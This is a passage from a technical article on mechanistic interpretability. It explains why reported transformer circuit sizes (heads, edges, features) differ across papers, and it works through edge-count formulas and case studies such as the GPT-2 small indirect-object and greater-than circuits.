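# Reported sizes of transformer circuits and attribution graphs

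## What a transformer circuit is and what its size counts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by tracing the computations inside it. They often look for circuits, which are parts of a network that they consider responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Papers usually report the circuit's size.

Reported circuit sizes are hard to compare because papers count different things. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) redraws the same circuit with 1,041 edges. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) have about a hundred active features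 at every token of a prompt, so the graph for a prompt of twenty or thirty tokens starts with thousands of features.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the vector the model starts from, then after layer $\ell$ the stream holds

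$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLP in layer $k$. This is the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field, leaving out some rescaling between layers.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector at the receiving token, the key matrix produces one at every token up to that point, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each of those tokens gets. The value matrix extracts the content to be moved, and the output matrix writes the weighted sum of that content into the residual stream at the receiving token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads. A multi-layer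 perceptron (MLP) layer works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and adds the result back to the stream.

Since the stream is a sum, whatever a part writes stays there until a later part cancels it. A head in layer 9 can therefore directly read what a head in layer 0 wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this with "virtual weights", which can be computed for any pair of layers by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. They describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

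When researchers draw a transformer as a graph, they draw an edge from each part to every later part, including those several layers away. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, which is one reason edge counts are so much higher than head counts.

### Two senses of the word

A computational graph represents the model as nodes and directed edges. Each node is a part of the model, and an edge means that the output of one node feeds the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges that is said to carry out one behaviour.

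Whoever draws the graph chooses its nodes, which can be whole heads and MLP layers, heads split into their query, key and value inputs, or single neurons. Any of these can have a separate node for each token position. The node count therefore depends on this choice as well as on the model.

Wang and colleagues use model components, specifically attention heads, as nodes. They note that this is coarser than an older usage from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, an image classification network. The nodes there are features, which are directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons, that respond to something like a curve or a dog's head. The edges are the weights between features. A curve detector, for instance, has positive weights from earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the shape of the curve. These circuits often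 had fewer than a dozen features, and their edges joined only adjacent layers.

Ameisen and colleagues brought the feature sense of "circuit" to large language models. They avoid whole heads and MLP layers because such large components do many unrelated jobs. Single neurons often mix unrelated concepts too, so Ameisen and colleagues train a separate sparse network to separate the features. The definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues now allows a node to be either a component or a feature.

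The two senses of circuit also differ in what an edge is. An edge in a component circuit is either included or left out. In the circuits of Olah and colleagues, an edge has a weight that is the same for every input. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues each describe a single prompt, and the strength of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of the source on that prompt times a weight, so it changes from prompt to prompt. There is therefore no fixed way to convert a count of one kind of edge into a count of another.

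### Testing a circuit on a prompt

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Producing it is called indirect object identification. To test a proposed circuit for this behaviour, researchers run the model on the prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated and compare the output with the intact model's. Ablating a part means overwriting its activation with something that lacks the relevant information, for which there are three common choices.

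Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zeros. It is simple, but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts may rely on the average output of an earlier part as a constant. They also got noisy results when they used it.

Mean ablation replaces a part's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. The average retains the information that a name comes next, but not which name it is.

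Corrupted-prompt ablation, also known as interchange or resample ablation, replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats in this prompt, so it doesn't single out one answer. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing the argument that using zeros or averages moves the model's activations too far from ones that can actually occur.

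The choice of ablation method affects which parts a circuit has to contain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs the share of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. The correct circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under corrupted-prompt ablation, which leaves it intact.

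The circuit's outputs are then compared with the full model's. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it produces probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the full model, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the average was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

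The logit difference looks at two tokens only. KL divergence compares the full distributions, with $P$ for the model, $Q$ for the circuit and the sum running over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "Mary" and "John" a combined probability of one half and the circuit gives them one quarter, while the ratio of "Mary" to "John" and the ratios among all other tokens stay the same. The circuit then recovers 100% of the logit difference, but the KL divergence is about 0.14.

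For their 1,041-edge version of the circuit, Conmy and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model on their prompts, and a KL divergence of 0.44. They recommend KL divergence in general, partly because a search that maximises logit difference can end with a circuit that does the task better than the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 heads that fails to match the model because it does better. On one type of prompt, under corrupted-prompt ablation, its margin for the right answer is 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model.

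### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues asked three things of a circuit, and later papers have kept the three words while changing some of the meanings.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. The 87% above is a faithfulness score: the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula that first subtracts the score left over when everything is ablated:

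$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the chosen score, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. If the fully ablated model still had a logit difference of 1.0, the 87% would become 82% by this formula.

The testing procedure affects the score far more than the formula does. Miller and colleagues retested the 26-head circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or corrupted activations, and whether they kept to the token positions in the original claim. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Even with the procedure fixed, the score can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated search methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit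 with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices for the task, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the test.

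Size matters because a computer can go through every subset of a small circuit's edges, but not of a large one's. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$.

Other papers use "completeness" for a simpler test, which measures how much of the behaviour survives after ablating only the circuit, so a lower score is better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a circuit of 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, which means that zeroing those neurons leaves the predicted word with a fifth of its original probability.

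Minimality concerns whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it changed the score after some suitable set of other heads had already been removed. Every head passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines several kinds of minimality. The loosest, quasi-minimality, requires just one part whose removal breaks faithfulness, so a circuit nearly as large as the model could qualify. The strictest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist. *MechRL* (2026) uses "minimality" to mean the number of edges. A smaller faithful circuit may therefore exist even when a paper calls its circuit minimal.

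### The facts a reported size needs

A size means little without four facts: the unit, the full-graph total, the cutoff and the faithfulness reached.

The unit is the kind of part counted, such as heads or edges, together with the rule for converting one kind into another. Conmy and colleagues converted a published circuit of 26 heads into 1,041 edges by splitting each head into query, key and value, connecting every head in a group to every head in the groups it feeds, and adding connections to the MLP layers, which the original count had left out. Geng and colleagues report 963 edges for the same circuit. For a circuit that completes Python documentation strings in a small four-layer model, the two papers report 37 and 24 edges, respectively.

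The full-graph total is the number of such units in the whole model. Twenty-six heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues count them as 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position.

A circuit's size depends on the cutoff for keeping components, and a stricter cutoff can make the circuit less faithful to the full model. On the documentation task, where the whole model has 1,377 edges, Conmy and colleagues ran one search algorithm at two thresholds. The strict one kept 34 edges and reached a KL divergence of 1.2; the lenient one kept 258 and reached 0.33, a closer match to the full model. Both counts are valid sizes for the circuit. Circuits found by hand have cutoffs too. Wang and colleagues' count of 26 heads includes only the eight backup heads that had the strongest effect once the main heads were removed.

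The reader also has to know whether the circuit covers one prompt or a dataset. Barez and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research. One looks for the components that reproduce a capability across a set of prompts, and the other traces how features led to the output on a single input. A single-prompt circuit can leave out anything needed only for other prompts. A dataset circuit's score is an average, which can hide large differences between prompts. For the 26 heads, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness could span as much as 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, with a few extreme prompts in the tens of thousands of percent.

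## Counting the edges of the whole model

The number of edges in a transformer's full graph depends mostly on the number of layers, $L$, and the number of attention heads in each layer, $H$. It also depends on what the researchers count as an edge. Totals reported for the whole of GPT-2 small range from 2,041 to 32,923, a factor of 16.

### A formula for the total

Take a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the embedding (the vectors the model starts from) and one for the output. Each part has an edge from every earlier part. Before the heads of layer $\ell$ come the embedding and $\ell-1$ full layers, each with $H$ heads and one MLP. The number of parts those heads can read from is therefore

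$$w_\ell = 1 + (H+1)(\ell-1).$$

In GPT-2 small, where $L$ and $H$ are both 12, this rises from 1 in the first layer to 144 in the last. Adding up all the layers gives a quantity that every later count reuses:

$$S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell = L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

For GPT-2 small, $S$ is 870. If each head has separate query, key and value inputs, a layer has $3H$ places where an edge can arrive, so the heads receive $3HS$ edges in all. An MLP reads everything the heads of its layer read, and also those $H$ heads themselves, which makes $S + HL$ edges for the MLPs together. The output node reads the embedding, every head and every MLP. The total is

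$$E = \underbrace{3HS}_{\text{into heads}} + \underbrace{S + HL}_{\text{into MLPs}} + \underbrace{1 + (H+1)L}_{\text{into the output}}.$$

For GPT-2 small that is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges, the same figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The paper describes the nodes as attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to all later ones. Taken literally, with one input per head, that description would yield only 11,611 edges, so the published figure fits only if each head has three inputs.

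Edges into heads make up 96% of the total, so the treatment of attention inputs matters far more than any other choice.

### Edges inside heads and edges from the embedding

Conmy and colleagues report a total of 32,923 edges for the same model, which is 432 more, or three for each of its 144 heads. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes this way of drawing the graph, in which each head becomes four linked nodes: its query, key and value, which receive edges from earlier parts of the model, and its output, which sends edges to later parts. The three extra edges link the query, key and value to the output.

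The edges inside an attention head add little information. Under corrupted-prompt ablation, cutting the edge from a head's query to its output has the same effect as cutting every edge into that query. These internal edges make up 1.3% of the total in GPT-2 small, so including them hardly changes a sparsity figure. In smaller models, they make up a larger share and affect the figure more.

Two of the models that Conmy and colleagues study have no MLPs, so $H+1$ becomes $H$ throughout and the term for edges into MLPs disappears. The model that completes Python documentation strings has four layers of eight heads. This gives 1,248 edges into heads, 33 into the output and 96 inside heads, which add up to the published total of 1,377. The other model, which they use to study induction (the continuation of a phrase that appeared earlier in the text), has two layers of eight heads. This gives 240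 + 17 + 48 = 305 edges, which also matches the published total. Edges inside heads make up 7% of the total in the first model and 16% in the second.

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads each. The formula gives 3,877,661 edges, but their results table lists 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 is the number of edges that leave the embedding: three for each of the 1,600 heads, one for each of the 40 MLPs and one for the output. The table therefore seems to leave out both the embedding and the internal edges.

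Other parts of the paper don't quite fit that reading. The equation that defines the method has a switch for every edge from the embedding, and the text elsewhere rounds the total to 3.88 million, whereas 3,872,820 would round to 3.87 million. The exact match on seven digits is strong evidence of how someone computed the total, but only the software could settle which edges the search was able to remove. The discrepancy of 4,841 edges hardly matters for the size of a circuit, since it is about 0.125% of the total.

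### How many inputs attention has

Conmy and colleagues used more than one graph. For the circuit in their opening figure, they did not split heads into query, key and value, which let the search finish in eight minutes on one GPU. With one input per head, the term $3HS$ becomes $HS$, giving the total of 11,611 edges for GPT-2 small mentioned above. This is about a third of the total for the split graph, so a percentage for a circuit from the unsplit graph would have to use the smaller denominator. Their later software supports only the split version.

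*Circuit Condensation* uses a much coarser graph, with 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small. Each head still writes to the stream as its own node, but the totals fit a single attention input per layer, shared by all the heads in that layer. The term for edges into heads is then $S$, and 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041. The same rule reproduces the total of 43,993 for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads. Such a graph can show that attention in layer 9 reads from a certain head in layer 7, but not which layer 9 head does so.

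The coarse graph still describes the model completely in one sense. Before removing any edges, the researchers checked that the full graph reproduced the original model, and its logits agreed to within 0.06%. Any sound graph should pass this test, whether it has two thousand edges or thirty thousand, so passing it isn't evidence for one total over another.

A circuit's share of the edges in one graph does not determine its share in the other. *Circuit Condensation* reports a circuit of 453 edges for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which is 22% of the 2,041 edges in the graph with shared attention inputs. Each edge into a shared attention input corresponds to 36 edges in the split graph, one for each of the three inputs to each of the twelve heads. Each edge into an MLP or the output corresponds to one. Depending on where the 453 edges end, the equivalent set could be anything from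 1.4% to 50% of the split graph's 32,491 edges.

In many newer models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which also makes the edge count ambiguous. Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads. If $G$ is the number of key-value pairs, a layer has $H + 2G$ distinct attention inputs instead of $3H$, here 48 instead of 96. Leaving out internal edges, Qwen3-4B has 1,022,815 edges if each shared key and value counts once, and 2,022,463 if they count again for every query head that uses them. Both counts are valid, but a circuit's sparsity means little unless its own edges are counted the same way.

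The published totals and the rules that reproduce them are as follows.

| Model | Layers × heads | Counting rule | Edges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | Hanna and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | The same, plus three edges inside each head | 32,923 | Conmy and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | One attention input per layer | 2,041 | *Circuit Condensation* |
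| Documentation-string model | 4 × 8, no MLPs | Separate inputs, plus edges inside heads | 1,377 | Conmy and colleagues |
| Induction model | 2 × 8, no MLPs | Separate inputs, plus edges inside heads | 305 | Conmy and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 × 40 | Separate inputs, no edges from the embedding | 3,872,820 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 × 32 | One attention input per layer | 43,993 | *Circuit Condensation* |

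### One node per token position

All of these graphs treat a head as one node however long the prompt is. An edge is then in the circuit at every token or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, instead give each part a separate node at every token position. The ordinary edges repeat at each position, and attention adds new ones between positions. For each head, three edges (query, key and value) join every pair of a receiving token and a token it can attend to, including itself. On a prompt of $T$ tokens this gives

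$$E_T = T\,E + 3HL\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With a single token, GPT-2 small has 32,491 + 432 = 32,923 edges, which matches the total from Conmy and colleagues. They count three edges inside each head, which are the attention edges that remain when the graph ignores position.

For indirect object identification, Haklay and colleagues report an average of 593,474 edges per prompt in GPT-2 small, 18 times the ordinary total. This average is for the prompts in which the indirect object is the first name, and by the formula, those prompts average a little over 16 tokens. They also study a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The printed total for this task appears to be missing a digit, but the formula gives 423,588 edges for its 12-token prompts.

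In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 query heads, the average for the name task is 25.7 million edges. The query heads in each layer share eight key heads and eight value heads. If the graph counts the shared heads once per query head, the average fits prompts of about 16 tokens. If it counted each shared head only once, the prompts would have to be about 30 tokens long, nearly twice their length in GPT-2 small. So the graph almost certainly counts them once per query head.

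The larger graph changes which edges look important as well as how many there are. Automated methods often score each edge by its effect on the output and add up the scores across positions, so a positive effect at one token can cancel a negative effect at another. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings. Using the same ranking rule on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Adding up scores can also rank an edge with small effects at many tokens above one with a large effect at a single token. A comparison designed to isolate this second problem gave similar figures, 17.5% and 3.6%.

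On the year task, circuits that distinguish token positions matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. This comparison must count an ordinary edge once for every position where it operates, so 100 ordinary edges become 1,200 on a 12-token prompt. Position-level edge counts are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary counts from other papers.

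Prompts of different lengths complicate the count further, since the tenth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, such as the first name or the phrase "to the store", and select the circuit from a graph with one position per span. They expand each chosen edge into all the token-level edges it covers and report the average circuit size across prompts. Their hand-made scheme for the name task has nine spans, so they search about 312,000 edges in GPT-2 small, roughly half the token-level total.

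Some graphs are only partly split by token position. In a study of gendered pronouns, Conmy and colleagues gave five tokens their own nodes and grouped the others together. For the documentation-string task, they ignored position to save time, although earlier work had found that one head does two jobs at different tokens, which their graph cannot separate.

### Why percentages do not carry over between models

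In the split graph, three edges join any two heads in different layers. A model with $n = HL$ heads has about $n^2/2$ pairs of heads, and in a deep model most pairs lie in different layers, so the total is close to $1.5\,n^2$. This estimate gives 31,104 edges for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 3.84 million for CodeLlama-13B, which has 1,600. Both are within 5% of the exact count. CodeLlama-13B has 11 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 119 times as many edges. Making every head and MLP wider would add weights but leave the number of edges unchanged.

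A fixed percentage allows far larger circuits in larger models. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, which is about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. The same range would be about 39,000 to 77,000 edges in CodeLlama-13B, far too many for anyone to inspect. In the induction model, 1% is three edges.

Comparing sparsity is just as misleading when two circuits have the same number of edges. Two published circuits each have 1,041 edges: the hand-found name circuit in GPT-2 small, as Conmy and colleagues redraw it, and one that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B. The first contains 3.2% of its model's edges and the second 0.03%. By sparsity, the second looks a hundred times smaller, but a person trying to understand it has the same number of connections to explain. At the second circuit's sparsity, a circuit in GPT-2 small would have about nine edges.

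Squaring also makes a circuit generally look much sparser in edges than in heads, even when it includes every connection between its heads. Keeping a share $p$ of the heads, with all the connections among them, keeps roughly $p^2$ of the edges. For the name circuit, with 18% of the heads, that gives 3.3%, close to the 3.2% above. The agreement is partly luck, since the redrawn circuit adds MLPs and omits many connections between its heads.

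## Reading head counts in circuits found by hand

The size of a circuit found by hand depends partly on where the researchers stopped looking. They trace a behaviour back from the output, keep the parts with the clearest effects, and stop when they judge the remaining effects too small to matter. The total number of edges in a model, by contrast, follows from its architecture and a counting rule.

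### The 26 heads of the name circuit

Wang and colleagues built their prompts, such as the one about Mary and John, from 15 sentence templates. To find the heads responsible for picking the right name, they introduced path patching, which measures how strongly one head affects a chosen later part of the model without going through other heads. The method needs a second prompt, here the same sentence with three unrelated names, and has four steps:

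1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, holding every head at its stored value except the head under test, which gets its value from the altered prompt. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiving part gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt one last time, give the receiving part the recorded input, and see how far the logit difference falls.

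They started with the output as the receiving part. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed strongly towards the right name, and two heads pushed against it. Next they took the queries of the three helpful heads as the receiving part and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. The values and keys of those four led to seven heads in layers 0 to 6, and the keys of some of those seven led to two more. These steps gave 18 heads, and a later check for missed heads added the other eight.

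| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
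| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Affect the answer mainly when the name movers are missing |

As a check, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have ruined the model's performance. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads now had a strong direct effect on the output. The researchers kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

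Leaving out the backup heads reduces the circuit to 18 heads and its share of the model's heads from 18% to 12.5%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the smaller count in its list of hand-found circuits. Both counts are reasonable, because the backups contribute little on an ordinary prompt and an account of the intact model can mostly omit them, but they are needed to predict what happens after an ablation.

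As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a 13-head circuit with no backup or negative heads and fewer duplicate token and induction heads (two of each). Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's, compared with 0.46 for the full 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit is more faithful by their definition, so faithfulness can't be the reason for including the other 13 heads.

The argument for including the extra 13 heads is that they make the circuit more complete. When random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed, the 13-head circuit diverged much more from the model than the 26-head circuit. But a greedy search for damaging subsets found similarly large gaps for both circuits. Those subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, so they gave little indication of what was missing.

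The head count also depends on whether the two negative heads are included. The full 26-head circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, below the model's 3.56. Removing the negative heads leaves 24 heads and raises the logit difference to 4.07, which is too high by about the same amount. A researcher looking for the circuit that does the task best would leave the negative heads out, while one trying to explain the model's actual confidence would keep them.

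A count of 26 heads also gives equal weight to heads of very unequal importance. Removing duplicate token head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) lowers the logit difference by 1.30, or 37% of the model's score, once the other two heads of its class are gone. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers it by 0.04, and only after all the name movers and negative heads have been removed.

The classes have some independent support. Haklay and colleagues swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored how well the published classes grouped similar heads on a scale from −1 to 1. The six classes other than the backups scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The classes separate the heads better than chance but far from cleanly, so the number of heads in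 each class is less certain than it appears in the table.

### Converting heads into pairs and edges

Wang and colleagues get 1.1% instead of 18% when they count pairs of a head and a token position, because each head in the circuit acts at only one position. The duplicate token heads, for instance, act at the second "John", and the name movers act at the last token. If 26 pairs are 1.1% of the total, there are about 2,360 pairs, or 144 heads at each of about 16 tokens. Adding words to the prompt would lower the percentage without changing the circuit.

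About an eighth of the 1,041 edges that Conmy and colleagues count, 124 in all, join two heads. The original diagram links 88 pairs of heads. In 52 of these pairs, one of the four S-inhibition heads feeds the query of one of the 13 heads that write names to the output, which takes one edge per pair. The other 36 pairs connect through both keys and values, which takes two edges per pair, or 72 in total.

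Most of the rest, about 690 edges, link the 26 heads to the model's 12 MLPs, with one edge from a head to each later MLP and three from an MLP to each later head. Most of the edges therefore involve parts of the model that Wang and colleagues chose not to study.

Adding the MLPs to the count is still reasonable. Path patching lets MLPs recompute, so a "direct" link between two heads can run through any MLP in between. The task also depends on the MLPs. Ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other one does little, but ablating all eleven after the first lowers the difference to −1.1. The 26 heads reproduce the behaviour only with the model's MLPs in place.

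The edge version also recovers less of the model's logit difference, 79% compared with 87% for the heads. The gap is hard to interpret because Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template and replaced activations with corrupted ones instead of averages.

### Greater-than and its MLPs

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, also studied GPT-2 small and found a circuit that a head count would summarize poorly. The circuit handles a task in which the end year must come after the starting year. They score the model by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years. GPT-2 small scores 81.7% on 10,000 such prompts.

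Path patching used a second prompt in which the last two digits of the starting year were changed to 01. Nearly any end year is valid on that prompt, so a component that carries the starting year gives the wrong information. The largest direct effects on the output came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and from head 9.1. An MLP has no direct access to earlier tokens, so it must get the starting year from other components. Patching the inputs to these MLPs pointed to seven heads in layers 5 to 9, including 9.1.

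The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs. When the circuit gets the normal prompt and the rest of the model gets the 01 prompt, the score is 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the original performance. When the prompts are swapped, the score is −36.6%, meaning the model gives more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

This circuit has seven heads, 5% of those in GPT-2 small, so by head count it is about a quarter the size of the name circuit. But the heads mostly deliver the starting year, and the MLPs do the comparison. Counting each MLP as one node also hides its 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues needed the top 100 or 200 neurons in the layer 10 MLP to see a pattern much like that of the whole layer.

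The circuit also starts partway through the model. An appendix traces it back to the input tokens, adding the MLPs in layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, for a total of ten heads and eight MLPs. This fuller circuit scores 71.5%, almost the same as the shorter one. Which size to report depends on whether the question is how the model compares the years or how it gets from the text to the answer.

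Haklay and colleagues later listed eight heads and four MLPs, one head more than Hanna and colleagues. The extra head is 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues do not name for this task but add for a related one, in which the model continues a list of increasing years.

Conmy and colleagues expressed the circuit as 262 edges, about 0.8% of the model's total. On a sample of 100 prompts, this version scored 72% and had a KL divergence of 0.078, while the full model scored 84%.

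The figure of 262 depends heavily on which inputs to the middle-layer heads' queries are counted. The original circuit lets these queries receive input from everything before them. Conmy and colleagues found that these connections would make up more than half of the circuit's edges, and as a compromise they kept only the ones from early MLPs. By the formula for the full graph, a head in layer 5 can read from 66 earlier parts, and a head in layer 9 from 118. The seven middle-layer heads would have 631 query edges in total, which would bring the circuit to nearly 900 edges.

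Leaving those edges out may not be harmless. Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting the queries and keys together lowered performance by 15%, even though the queries would be expected to matter little, since the heads should look at the starting year whatever its value. Their test of the fuller circuit also gives the queries normal input throughout, so its score depends on connections that a short list of heads and MLPs does not show.

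### Eight heads, with 37 edges or 464

The small model that completes Python documentation strings has 32 heads and no MLPs, so its circuit should be easier to convert. The prompt contains a function with arguments such as "size", "shape" and "option", followed by documentation that describes them one by one. After the entry for "size", the model should name "shape". Conmy and colleagues credit the circuit to Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who identified eight heads by hand. Heimersheim and Janiak also suggested which links between the heads mattered most, but lacked the software to test individual edges.

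Conmy and colleagues tested two versions. The smaller keeps only the suggested links and has 37 edges, or 2.7% of the model's 1,377. The larger keeps all the connections of the eight heads and has 464 edges, or 34%. One passage in the paper gives 39 edges for the smaller version, but the results table and diagram both give 37. The smaller version also leaves out two of the eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, which they judged irrelevant to these prompts.

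The paper describes the larger version as including all connections between the eight heads, but these connections can't account for 464 edges. Three of the heads are in layer 0, two in layer 1, one in layer 2 and two in layer 3. Linking each head to all three inputs of every head in a later layer takes 69 edges. Including the embedding, the output and the edges inside the heads brings the total to only 126.

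Another rule gives 465 edges, which is within one edge of the published number. It counts every edge that leaves the embedding or one of the eight heads, even if the edge leads to a head outside the circuit, plus the edges inside the eight heads. These edges are also the ones that remain after ablating the outputs of the other 24 heads and leaving everything else alone, which is the usual way to test a set of heads.

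If this is where 464 came from, nearly three quarters of those edges lead into heads whose outputs the test discards, so a circuit with only the other 126 or so edges would behave identically. The difference between 37 and 464 would then reflect the choice of which idle edges to count more than the number of links the heads need.

Neither version reproduces the model well. The average logit difference between the right argument and a wrong one is 0.48 in the full model, −0.62 with 464 edges and −1.6 with 37, so both circuits tend to give a wrong argument the higher logit. Their KL divergences are 0.83 and 1.1. Both versions merge all token positions, which may be part of the problem. Still, a short list of edges that a person finds plausible can be a poor substitute for the model, and nobody had tested this list when it was first published.

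### Sizes for other tasks

Researchers have analysed other tasks in a similar way, with different rules for when to stop. The table compares some of their circuits with the three above.

| Task | Model | Reported unit and size | Match to the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once | GPT-2 small | 26 heads | 87% of logit difference | Wang and colleagues |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 7 heads and 4 MLPs | 89.5% of probability difference | Hanna and colleagues (2023) |
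| Next argument in documentation | Four-layer model | 8 heads | Logit difference −0.62, model 0.48 | Conmy and colleagues |

The sizes of the remaining circuits need some explanation first, so they follow in a second table below.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Path patching ranked the heads but gave no clear cutoff, so they took 90 heads in four groups. They then dropped every head that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance once a suitable set of other heads was removed. This left 72 heads, about 7% of the model's 1,024.

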